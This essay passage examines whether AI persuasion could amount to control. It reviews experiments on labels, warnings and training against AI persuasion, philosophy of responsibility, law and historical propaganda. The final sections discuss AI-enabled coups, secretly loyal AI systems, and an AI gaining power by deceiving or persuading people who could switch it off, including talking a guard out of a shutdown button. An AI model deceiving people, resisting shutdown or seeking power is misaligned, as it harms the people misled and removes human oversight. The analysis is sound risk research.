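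A related objection is that the checks evolved when people mostly heard from neighbours and relatives they would meet again. A chatbot that lies to a stranger doesn't risk losing a friendship, as a lying friend may, and the stranger can't see the instructions it is following. Mercier accepts that modern life differs from the conditions in which the checks evolved, but thinks the difference mostly makes people too suspicious. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have usually heard the correct advice and rejected it. This reply is reasonable for public opinion but weaker for fraud, because a victim who believes a swindler and rejects his bank's warning is too trusting as well as too suspicious.

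The experiments on AI persuasion are also evidence against his view. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with expert persuaders, participants barely noticed when their partner's claims were false, and false claims were as strongly linked as true ones to participants feeling they had learned a lot. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

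Mercier could answer that the participants had almost nothing at stake, so his theory predicts that they would be careless. That is fair, and nobody has tested whether people spot a chatbot's false claims when their own savings depend on it. But people do lose their savings to fraud, even with that much at stake. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with Mercier that people are slow to accept new ideas, but argues that he underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work. Before the recent experiments, Mercier told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't worried about AI persuasion, though he also said that language models were not his area.

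Open vigilance also protects people only against messages they would be wrong to believe. An offer of £5,000 to burn down a warehouse, or a threat to publish someone's photographs, may be genuine. The recipient can check the plausibility, the source and the motive, find nothing false, and still have to decide whether to comply. If he refuses, it will be because of conscience, fear of prison or not needing the money.

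### Labels

If people judge messages partly by their source, telling them that the source is an AI might help. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system.

The evidence suggests that labeling messages as AI-generated will do little to reduce persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, but they changed their minds about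 as much as people who saw no label.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive if they carried an AI label. But that experiment measured how people rated the arguments, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether people's own views changed. Someone can rate an AI's argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it.

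The researchers chose little-known policies on which few people had firm views, and the messages were dry and factual. An AI label might matter more on an emotional personal story, since a machine has no such story of its own.

A label is even less likely to help in a conversation with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label before and during the chat. Participants learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98 to 99% of them in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

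### Warnings and training

A third group in the same experiment saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a named policy with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. In this group, the chatbot moved opinions by only 6.3 points, about half as much. Participants argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't become much angrier or leave early.

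People who have no access to the instructions can benefit from a much vaguer warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by an estimated 48%. Also telling them which side the model would take made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, so they seem to have become warier of this conversation but not of chatbots in general.

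The two results agree well, but the 48% should be interpreted cautiously. Without a warning, participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments moved by only about 8 points on average, and by much less on some topics than others. The warnings' average effect, measured in points instead of percentages, was about 2 points. Their paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

These findings also help explain why the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments swayed voters who expected the chatbots to try to persuade them. Knowing about the attempt apparently reduces its effect but doesn't eliminate it.

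Training might work better than a warning, especially if it changes what people do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had participants play a language model in training. They predicted the next word, copied example answers and chose replies that would score higher. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each participant then met an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them by any means, or recommended hotels. The AI's odds of success were 42% lower after the training.

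This estimate is very uncertain because the 274 participants were spread over three tasks and two groups. The true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The participants also did not behave as if the money were their own. They were earning $12 an hour, but those in the control group who agreed to donate named an average of $63. The AI's success rate was lower after training in all three tasks, including the one that resembled a swindle. This is encouraging, but the result needs repeating with real money.

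Recognising a trick doesn't always help people judge what is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an analysis of 33 experiments in which people learned about common manipulation techniques in advance. They became better at telling reliable from unreliable content. But in five other studies, people who had learned to spot emotional manipulation were no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Nearly all this work used posts and headlines. A chatbot that is useful for nine messages and manipulative in the tenth may be harder to catch.

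A very specific warning can also fail to undo the effect of a vivid fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In one experiment, the average rating was 2.14 among those who got no warning, 0.62 among those who had read beforehand that the video was a deepfake, and −0.29 in a control group for whom background noise hid the confession. Most participants relied on the video, including people who said they knew it was fake.

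The official was invented, so some participants may have treated the video as part of a story in which he really was guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky admit that they can't rule this out. A later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested whether such warnings worked better when people were also given reasons to doubt the witness in the video, and found that they did not.

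The larger difficulty with all these measures is who would use them. Swindlers will not attach their instructions to their messages. A law-abiding campaign or company might if the law required it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit because the sender could lie. A general warning doesn't depend on the sender's honesty, so schools, banks and phone makers could give it, but people may stop noticing it after seeing it many times.

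### Acting on one's own desires

The claim that people's actions remain their own doesn't depend on how often they resist. A man who presses a button because he believes everything a chatbot tells him still presses it himself, for reasons he could state. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that is enough to make the act his own.

Harry Frankfurt's influential paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes people's desires from their desires about which desires should move them to act. Frankfurt imagines two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes he didn't act on it. The other is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Both take the drug, but the second acts on a desire he endorses, and Frankfurt considers him responsible for taking it.

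The man who set fire to his brother's car after his chatbot kept encouraging his grievance against his brother resembles the unwilling addict if he despises his own anger as he lights the match. If he is proud of the anger, he is responsible on Frankfurt's view, even if the chatbot caused most of it. Frankfurt accepted this consequence, later writing that once a person identifies with the motives he acts on, it doesn't matter how he came to have them.

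Alfred Mele thinks it matters how people come to have their values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works all day because she values philosophy above everything else. Beth is equally gifted but also values other things. The dean wants her to publish more, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to her work, thinks it over and approves. She and Ann now endorse the same desires to the same degree, yet it is hard to believe that Beth's new life is her own in the way that Ann's is. Mele thinks this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to shape her own values and left her with values she can't practically get rid of.

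A chatbot can't secretly replace a person's values, as brainwashers do to Beth in Alfred Mele's thought experiment. It has to use words, which she would read, interpret and perhaps reject. But many cases fall between an open argument and a secret operation, such as a companion chatbot that spends a year flattering a lonely user's worst ideas. On Mele's approach, the user's responsibility depends on how far the chatbot engaged his judgement and how far it bypassed it. This distinction is close to the usual one between persuasion and manipulation, and just as hard to draw in practice.

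### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a more radical conclusion. He asks his readers to imagine that Professor Plum kills a Ms White for his own advantage. Plum isn't acting on a compulsion. He wants to kill her, endorses the wish, and would have held back if the reasons against it had been strong enough. Pereboom then tells the story in four ways:

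1. Neuroscientists use a device to alter Plum's brain just before he deliberates, which ensures that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, with the same result.
3. His family and community trained him so strictly in childhood that he reasons this way.
4. Nobody manipulated him, but the laws of nature and earlier events made his decision inevitable, as they would make every decision if determinism is true.

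Most people feel that Plum doesn't deserve blame when neuroscientists have just altered his brain. Pereboom then argues that each case differs from the next only in ways that don't affect blame. Programming someone 30 years earlier seems no better than doing it this morning, and a sufficiently strict upbringing could have the same effect as programming. If so, Plum doesn't deserve blame in the last case either. And if determinism is true, neither does anyone else, because everyone is then in the same position as Plum in the last case.

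Compatibilists, who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism, have two main replies. Some look for a difference between the cases, for example that a normal upbringing lets a child develop and revise his own values. Michael McKenna instead starts with the ordinary Plum, who has the same kind of history as everyone else, and says it is at least an open question whether he is to blame. If Pereboom is right that the cases don't differ in any way that matters, it must also be an open question whether the manipulated Plum is to blame.

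McKenna's reply is less strange than it sounds. People may be reluctant to blame Plum partly because the neuroscientists, who arranged the murder, are much worse and naturally draw most of the anger. But blaming one person more doesn't require blaming another less. Nobody thinks a recruit is half as guilty of a killing because a gang boss talked him into it.

McKenna's position also limits what the claim about authorship can establish. Pereboom stipulates that the neuroscientists' plan is certain to succeed. If Plum might still be responsible, then showing that a man is responsible for an act doesn't show that nobody else brought it about.

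### What courts do

Courts have to decide cases even though philosophers still disagree about Plum. The table shows, in simplified form, how English criminal law treats people who commit a serious crime because of a message.

| Message | Person who acts on it | Person who sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of death or serious injury | Often has a defence, but not to murder | Guilty |
| Threat to reveal a secret | Guilty | Guilty |
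| Offer of money | Guilty | Guilty |
| Argument or plea | Guilty | Guilty if he meant to encourage the crime |
| Lie that hides what the act is | Usually not guilty | Guilty, as if he had done it himself |

Duress, the defence in the first row, is available only if a sober person of reasonable firmness would also have given in, and it fails if the defendant could safely have gone to the police. Courts deny it to people who kill, because they expect a person to risk his own life rather than take an innocent one. A man who commits a robbery because an AI agent has threatened to tell his wife about an affair would not have this defence, though a judge might give him a shorter sentence.

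The last row is the doctrine of innocent agency. In an English case from 1840, a woman who wanted to kill her baby gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said it was medicine. The nurse put it on a shelf, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder as if she had given the dose herself. The women who smeared nerve agent on Kim Jong-nam would also have been innocent agents if their story about a television prank was true. The Kentucky assistant manager, by contrast, could see what she was doing to her employee, and a court convicted her of unlawful imprisonment.

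Criminal courts mostly assume that adults make their own decisions unless they are threatened or deceived, but there are exceptions. Conrad Roy, an 18-year-old from Massachusetts, died by suicide in 2014 after his girlfriend, Michelle Carter, had urged him on in messages and phone calls. When he had second thoughts, she told him to go through with it. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, although she had used only words and was miles away. In 2019 the state's highest court upheld the conviction and rejected her argument that free speech protected what she had said.

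Civil courts go further in protecting people from their own decisions. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), an Englishwoman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it nearly all her property. Nobody had threatened or lied to her. The Court of Appeal still thought the superior had such strong influence over her that she could have recovered what was left of the money if she had asked sooner. This doctrine, undue influence, could matter a great deal if someone gives his savings to the company behind a companion chatbot.

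All these rules work best when a human sender has a guilty mind. If an AI agent lies to a courier to complete its task, and its operator neither intended nor foresaw the lie, the courier is innocent and no court can convict the program. The operator or developer may have to pay damages for negligence, but there may be no criminal, a gap in the law that leaves the courier unprotected from the lie.

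### Treating citizens as dupes

Some liberals think that the fear of AI persuasion is more dangerous than the persuasion itself. If governments accept that citizens can't judge what they read, they have an excuse to decide what citizens may read. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the US Constitution protects AI output because the public has a right to receive information. He says that attempts to restrict it are based on the assumption that "citizens cannot be trusted to think for themselves".

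In 1972, the philosopher Thomas Scanlon proposed that a government may not ban speech merely because it leads people to believe that a harmful act is worth doing. He reasoned that a listener who is persuaded has made the reason his own, so the harm is his doing. He later decided that his principle was too strict, partly because it would rule out some sensible restrictions on advertising.

Harari suggested creating an agency to approve AI tools as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The economist Pierre Lemieux, replying for Econlib in 2023, called the idea that the state would protect people from the robots a "tragic illusion". He expected the state to use the robots against disobedient citizens, and thought AI would be safer if it were spread among many owners. But he shared some of Harari's worry, and asked whether people would be streetwise enough to avoid being swindled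 and dominated.

This is a strong objection to bans on persuasive content. A government that could forbid AI from being too persuasive would be tempted to use that power first against its critics. Such a ban would also cover chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories, since their methods are much the same as those of chatbots that spread such theories.

The objection that regulation treats citizens as fools is much weaker against rules on deception and threats. Laws against fraud don't make that assumption. An Arup employee was suspicious and still fell for a faked video call. Anyone can reach a false conclusion from false evidence, and a law that punishes whoever faked the evidence leaves people freer to rely on their own judgement.

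Disclosure can also respect people's judgement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants could still read everything the chatbot wrote, but knowing its purpose halved its persuasive effect. The researchers suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Barthold might still object, because American courts are also suspicious of laws that force people to speak. But he couldn't object that such a rule treats citizens as unable to think, because disclosure only works if people can use the information to judge for themselves.

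### Blame does not make people safe

Holding people responsible does offer some protection. Fear of prison is one reason most people ignore an offer of money for arson, and this fear works only because courts punish those who accept. A person who expects to be held responsible for an act also has a reason to ask what the act is for.

A person can be to blame for an act even if someone else could have predicted and arranged it. Suppose a message to a million people leads ten of them to start fires. Each of the ten could have refused, and a court would be right to convict them all. But the sender still got roughly the number of fires he expected, and the fact that the arsonists acted freely doesn't reduce the harm to the people whose houses burned down.

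The same is true when the target is one chosen person. If an AI talks Hinton's imagined guard out of pressing the big red button, the guard may deserve all the blame in the inquiry's report, but the AI would still be running.

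## Whether messages can replace force in holding power

The last of the five premises in the case for control is that enough acts induced by messages, if they are of the right kind, amount to control. A sender whose message leads ten strangers to start fires has done a lot of damage but doesn't govern anyone. To hold power, he would need millions of people to pay their taxes and obey the police for years. No experiment can test this premise, but rulers have combined messages with force for thousands of years, and in a few cases researchers have measured what the messages added.

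### Why rulers depend on opinion

An argument by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume seems to support Harari. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume asked why the few govern the many so easily. The governed are always stronger because there are more of them, so he concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of tyrants. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, "like men, by their opinion".

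The opinions Hume had in mind were that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. Subjects can hold these opinions without liking their ruler. Fear is secondary, because one man can overpower only a few people by himself. A tyrant is frightening only if people expect others to obey him. A soldier who despises the king may still fire on a crowd if he thinks the man next to him will fire too.

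Someone who wanted to rule by messages could change what people expect each other to do without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler, for example by using a swarm of AI accounts to fake agreement. But these expectations can collapse within hours once a crowd sees a few soldiers lower their rifles.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, made a similar argument by separating power from violence. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which depends on their numbers, whereas violence depends on tools. A robber with a gun can make a bank clerk obey instantly, but nobody can run a country that way, and she wrote that no government had ever relied on violence alone. Governments have always had much better weapons than rebels, yet revolutions succeed when soldiers stop obeying orders. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, the weapons changed hands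 within hours. When a student revolt shook France in 1968, President de Gaulle went to see his generals, and Arendt thought he had to win their support with concessions because orders would not have been enough.

These arguments show that every government needs people to believe certain things, but not that messages can replace force. The sultan had to win over the mamluks, but they controlled everyone else by force. Arendt thought that violence could always destroy power but never create it, and that Gandhi's non-violent campaign would have ended in a massacre if he had faced Stalin instead of the British. On both accounts, opinion decides whom the armed men obey. The unarmed majority's opinions matter less if the armed men are loyal and willing to shoot.

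### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised the murder of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Many writers have treated its broadcasts as a main cause of the killing, and they are probably the most famous example of messages that led ordinary people to commit murder.

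In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how much difference the station made by comparing villages that could receive RTLM with similar villages nearby where hills blocked the signal. Reception then depended on terrain rather than a village's politics. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have been misleading, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been more likely to tune in. He calculated reception in 1,065 villages and compared it with the number of people later prosecuted there for violence in the genocide.

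Villages with better RTLM reception had more killers. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage, a typical difference between villages, was associated with 12 to 13% more participants. Reception of another station that did not call for genocide had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants nationwide, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

The effect was proportionally larger among organised killers. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM added about 22,000 people to the militias and similar groups, more than a quarter of the 77,000 prosecuted in that category. It accounted for only about 7% of the 432,000 people prosecuted for less organised violence. About 16,000 of the extra militia members joined because neighbouring villages had reception, not because their own did. He thinks the broadcasts probably persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited other men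 face to face.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus had already argued that the station's influence was marginal. He compared four guesses about how far its signal reached with the dates on which violence began in different regions, and none fitted well. Most of the killing took place before 8 May, while most of the inflammatory broadcasts that the international tribunal cited came later. He also surveyed 210 convicted killers, chosen at random from 15 prisons. When he asked whether the radio had led them to take part, 85% of those who answered said no, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said an official, a local leader or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

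Killers' accounts of their own motives are unreliable, but a man looking for an excuse would have had some reason to blame the radio. The 15% who did blame it had committed more violence than the others and were more likely to have led attacks. Straus can't tell whether the broadcasts made these men more violent or violent men liked the broadcasts. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), published after Yanagizawa-Drott's study, he still concluded that the effects were marginal.

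Gordon Danning, then working for an American free-speech organisation, made a more direct challenge in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). He pointed out that reception in a village is a poor measure of who listened. People elsewhere in Africa carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars, and one Rwandan militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that reception data did not help Yanagizawa-Drott's model predict which villages had more killers. Given two villages at random, the model picked the more violent one 64.4% of the time with the data and 64.5% without it.

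This is a reason for caution about the 10% figure, but it doesn't show that RTLM had no effect. If the broadcasts increased the number of killers by a tenth, knowing which villages received them may improve predictions too little to notice, because villages differ in so many other ways. And if people in "unreachable" villages heard the broadcasts anyway, a comparison between villages would usually understate the station's influence. Danning's complaint would undermine the result only if the errors in measuring reception were correlated with the violence, which he thinks is possible because of where people lived and farmed.

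Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott agree more than their reputations suggest. Both treat recruitment in person as central, and if the radio accounted for 10% of the participants, the other 90% would have taken part without it. The broadcasters also promised listeners that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and warned that a Hutu who refused to help was an accomplice of the enemy. Listeners could believe the promise because the government backed the station, and the threat because militias and soldiers were killing thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Without armed men behind the station, the same words would have had much less effect.

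### Radio and the Nazis

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, tested this using two sudden changes in German radio broadcasts. In 1929 the democratic government began broadcasting political news in its own favour and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. The researchers estimated signal strength in each place and compared how the Nazi vote changed in areas with and without radio.

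The effect of radio on the Nazi vote reversed once the Nazis controlled the broadcasts. The researchers estimate that the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 without the broadcasts, instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi control, it won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% if radio had gone off the air in January. That difference of 2.9 percentage points is large for five weeks of campaigning, and was about a quarter of the party's total gain since the previous November.

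But Goebbels had the order of events wrong. The Nazis already had a third of the vote when a deal among politicians made Hitler chancellor, and he gained control of the radio by taking office. In the weeks before the March election, his government also suspended civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders. The party still did not win a majority, even with the radio, the arrests, and violent attacks on its opponents' meetings.

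Adena and colleagues also studied radio's effect once the dictatorship was secure. They counted anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and deportations of Jews before 1942, which mostly followed denunciations by other Germans. In places with a long history of anti-Semitism, better radio reception went with more of both. The researchers identified these places partly by whether their inhabitants had massacred Jews during the Black Death, almost 600 years earlier. In places where people had little history of anti-Semitism despite having Jewish neighbours, better reception went with fewer letters and deportations.

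The backlash is evidence that the broadcasts changed people's minds, and didn't only tell anti-Semites that it was safe to act. A signal that nobody will be punished shouldn't make people who don't want to hurt Jews even less willing to do so. The backlash also points to a weakness of broadcasting, which sends the same message to supporters and opponents. A chatbot could give opponents a milder message or none at all. That might be more useful to a dictator than tailoring arguments to each person, which has added little to the persuasiveness of AI messages in most experiments on opinions.

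### Facebook in Myanmar

Harari's own, more recent example is Myanmar, where from August 2017 the army burned villages and killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Harari puts most of the blame on people but some on Facebook's algorithms, which promoted hateful posts because such posts kept users on the site.

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018, and its findings support part of his account. It said that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. It called the site a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred, and the company's response slow and ineffective. But the mission did not estimate how many attacks resulted from posts. It called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook messages had led to real-world discrimination and violence.

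The mission also left little doubt that the army's senior generals had organised the killing, and it wanted prosecutors to investigate them for genocide. The army had driven out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and a similar number in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, so it clearly didn't need an algorithm to attack them. The posts may have made the 2017 campaign more popular among the Buddhist majority, or discouraged people from objecting. That would matter a good deal, but it is very different from an algorithm getting people to kill.

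### Rulers who hide their violence

In all these cases, messages prepared people for violence or helped to organise it. A government that tries to avoid open violence is a better candidate for rule by messages. Guriev and Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that such governments have become common. The typical twentieth-century dictator terrorised his citizens, but many recent ones hold elections, dress like businessmen and try to convince the public that they are competent.

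Guriev and Treisman collected data on how authoritarian rulers since the Second World War have kept control. Recent rulers used less violence than earlier ones, hid more of it and seldom imposed an official ideology. Their speeches were more about economic performance and public services, and less about enemies. In their later book *Spin Dictators*, Guriev and Treisman classified rulers who had lasted at least five years. Between those who took power in the 1970s and those who did so in the 2000s, the share who ruled mainly by spin rose from 13% to 53%, while the share who ruled mainly by fear fell from 60% to under 10%.

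In their model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and most citizens can't tell which. They judge by their own standard of living, by state propaganda and by what they hear from an informed minority of journalists, academics and business people. If enough citizens decide that the ruler is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can spend money on propaganda, on buying the informed minority's silence, on censoring those who won't be bought, or on police. But the money comes from the public, so spending more makes people poorer and gives them more reason to doubt his competence.

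Guriev and Treisman expect rule by information mostly in countries at a middling level of development. Manipulation fails when the educated minority is very large, because there are too many people to bribe or censor. When that minority is tiny, terror is cheaper than manipulation.

In Peru in the 1990s, for example, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records of the bribes he paid. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much as he paid a politician. He did not bother to bribe one small cable channel, and in September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman. Within about ten weeks, Fujimori had fled the country and lost the presidency.

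If Guriev and Treisman are right, a ruler can hold power with much less violence than people once thought. This is the closest thing to historical support for control by messages. The main objection, which they acknowledge, is that these rulers keep violence in reserve. Informational autocrats may fight ethnic rebels brutally or jail journalists on invented charges, and they can return to open repression, as Turkey's President Erdoğan may have done when he detained tens of thousands of people after the failed coup of 2016. Vladimir Putin was for years one of the best examples of a ruler by spin. After he invaded Ukraine in 2022, he made spreading what his government called false information about the army a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and police detained thousands of people who protested against the war.

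It is hard to know how much obedience in quiet years depends on this reserve of force. A government that killed its opponents in one decade may need to kill very few in the next, because everybody remembers. Counts of political killings would then fall even though people were obeying out of fear. The counts may also miss some repression, since Guriev and Treisman themselves find that recent autocrats hide it. Still, fear can't explain everything, because nobody would pay television owners so much for their help if propaganda made no difference.

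### What AI would add

The table compares the three episodes of violence, because the messages in each had a lot of help.

| | Rwanda, 1994 | Germany, 1933 | Myanmar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | The country's most popular radio station, which spoke for the government | All radio stations, under government control | Facebook, which for most users was the internet |
| Existing hostility | Civil war and decades of ethnic violence | Economic depression, hatred of the left and anti-Semitism | Decades of persecution of the Rohingya |
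| Armed organisation | Army and militias | Police and Nazi stormtroopers | Army |
| Estimated effect of the messages | About 10% of participants | 2.9 percentage points of the vote | Nobody has measured it |

AI makes messages cheap to produce, and it can read millions of private ones to find out who is angry and about what. That could help a ruler exploit a grievance, but the German evidence suggests that creating one is much harder, since propaganda backfired on people who didn't already share the hatreds it promoted.

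Control of the channel is harder to get. Most people who use AI to write propaganda have to compete for attention with everyone else who does. The exceptions are governments and the companies that run popular chatbots. A government that made one official assistant the only legal source of news would be in a better position than Goebbels, because the assistant could answer objections and report the people who made them. But the government would need police to keep people from using foreign assistants. Even then, people who couldn't afford meat would know the economy was in trouble, whatever the assistant told them.

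In Guriev and Treisman's model, AI may have its largest effect on censorship. Once a program can read everything people write, silencing the informed minority becomes much easier, and rule by information might spread to richer and better educated countries where Guriev and Treisman now expect it to fail. AI could also work against the ruler, because citizens who can ask an uncensored chatbot why prices are rising no longer depend on a brave journalist to tell them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who controls the chatbots people use.

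An armed organisation is the hardest thing to provide through messages. An AI system could pay strangers to carry out attacks, as human recruiters already do, but men hired by text for a single job are not an army, because they don't know or trust one another and have no reason to stay when someone starts shooting back. RTLM's broadcasts had the most effect among groups that could already gather men and hand out weapons. A government has such groups, so it can get far more out of AI propaganda than a swindler or an AI system acting alone can.

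### If machines replace soldiers and officials

Arendt allowed one exception to her rule that violence depends on support. She wrote that robot soldiers could let "one man with a pushbutton at his disposal" destroy anyone he liked, but she treated this as a remote possibility. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) take it seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, and their argument supports the opposite conclusion from Harari's.

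Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many people's help. Soldiers have to occupy government buildings, officials have to keep the electricity on and the taxes coming in, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government and gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If machines could fight and run ministries, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate, and such a refusal might never happen.

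Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a small group could exploit this. A head of state could insist on military AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a system to serve a particular person, and that system might pass on its loyalty if it helped build its successors. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into computer systems or design weapons. Davidson and colleagues think such a group could also use AI's persuasion skills, but their argument doesn't depend on this.

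If they are right, better AI could make mass persuasion less important. A ruler with enough robots that obeyed him would have little reason to care what most people thought. He also wouldn't need human soldiers to enforce his rule, so he could do without the support that Hume said even a sultan needed from his mamluks.

No ruler is in this position yet. Every army and civil service still runs on human labour, and military robots need fuel, spare parts and technicians who could go on strike. Automating an army would take years, during which the soldiers being replaced would still have their weapons. Other countries might also intervene with their own machines.

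A ruler would therefore depend most on other people's cooperation just before he stopped needing it, and messages could matter a great deal in those years. Deception would probably be more useful to him than argument. A defence minister might approve a fleet of armed drones to guard the border without knowing whose orders they would follow in a crisis. Engineers might install an update on the drones, thinking it was a routine repair. The ruler would need to deceive perhaps a few dozen such people instead of a nation.

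The same applies to an AI system trying to gain power for itself. Until it had machines that could act for it, it would have to get people to do the work. After that, it would need to persuade only the people who could still switch the machines off.

Which argument applies depends on how many people could stop a ruler by refusing. If he needs 100,000 soldiers and a million officials, Hume's argument applies, and the ruler has to maintain their belief in him year after year. Brief AI conversations seem badly suited to that, since most of the change in opinion they produce fades within months. Wages, fear of prison and control of the news have worked better. If he needs only 20 engineers, he can ignore public opinion, but he would have to bribe, threaten or deceive them, and there is little evidence that AI can reliably do this to chosen individuals.

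Davidson and colleagues want many people to remain able to refuse orders. They recommend dividing control of military AI among several people, auditing systems for secret loyalties, and building AI that will not help with a coup, no matter who orders it. A robot that refused to fire on a parliament would be acting as the Soviet troops did in 1991. But its refusal would be only as reliable as its training, and the people who trained it might be planning the coup.
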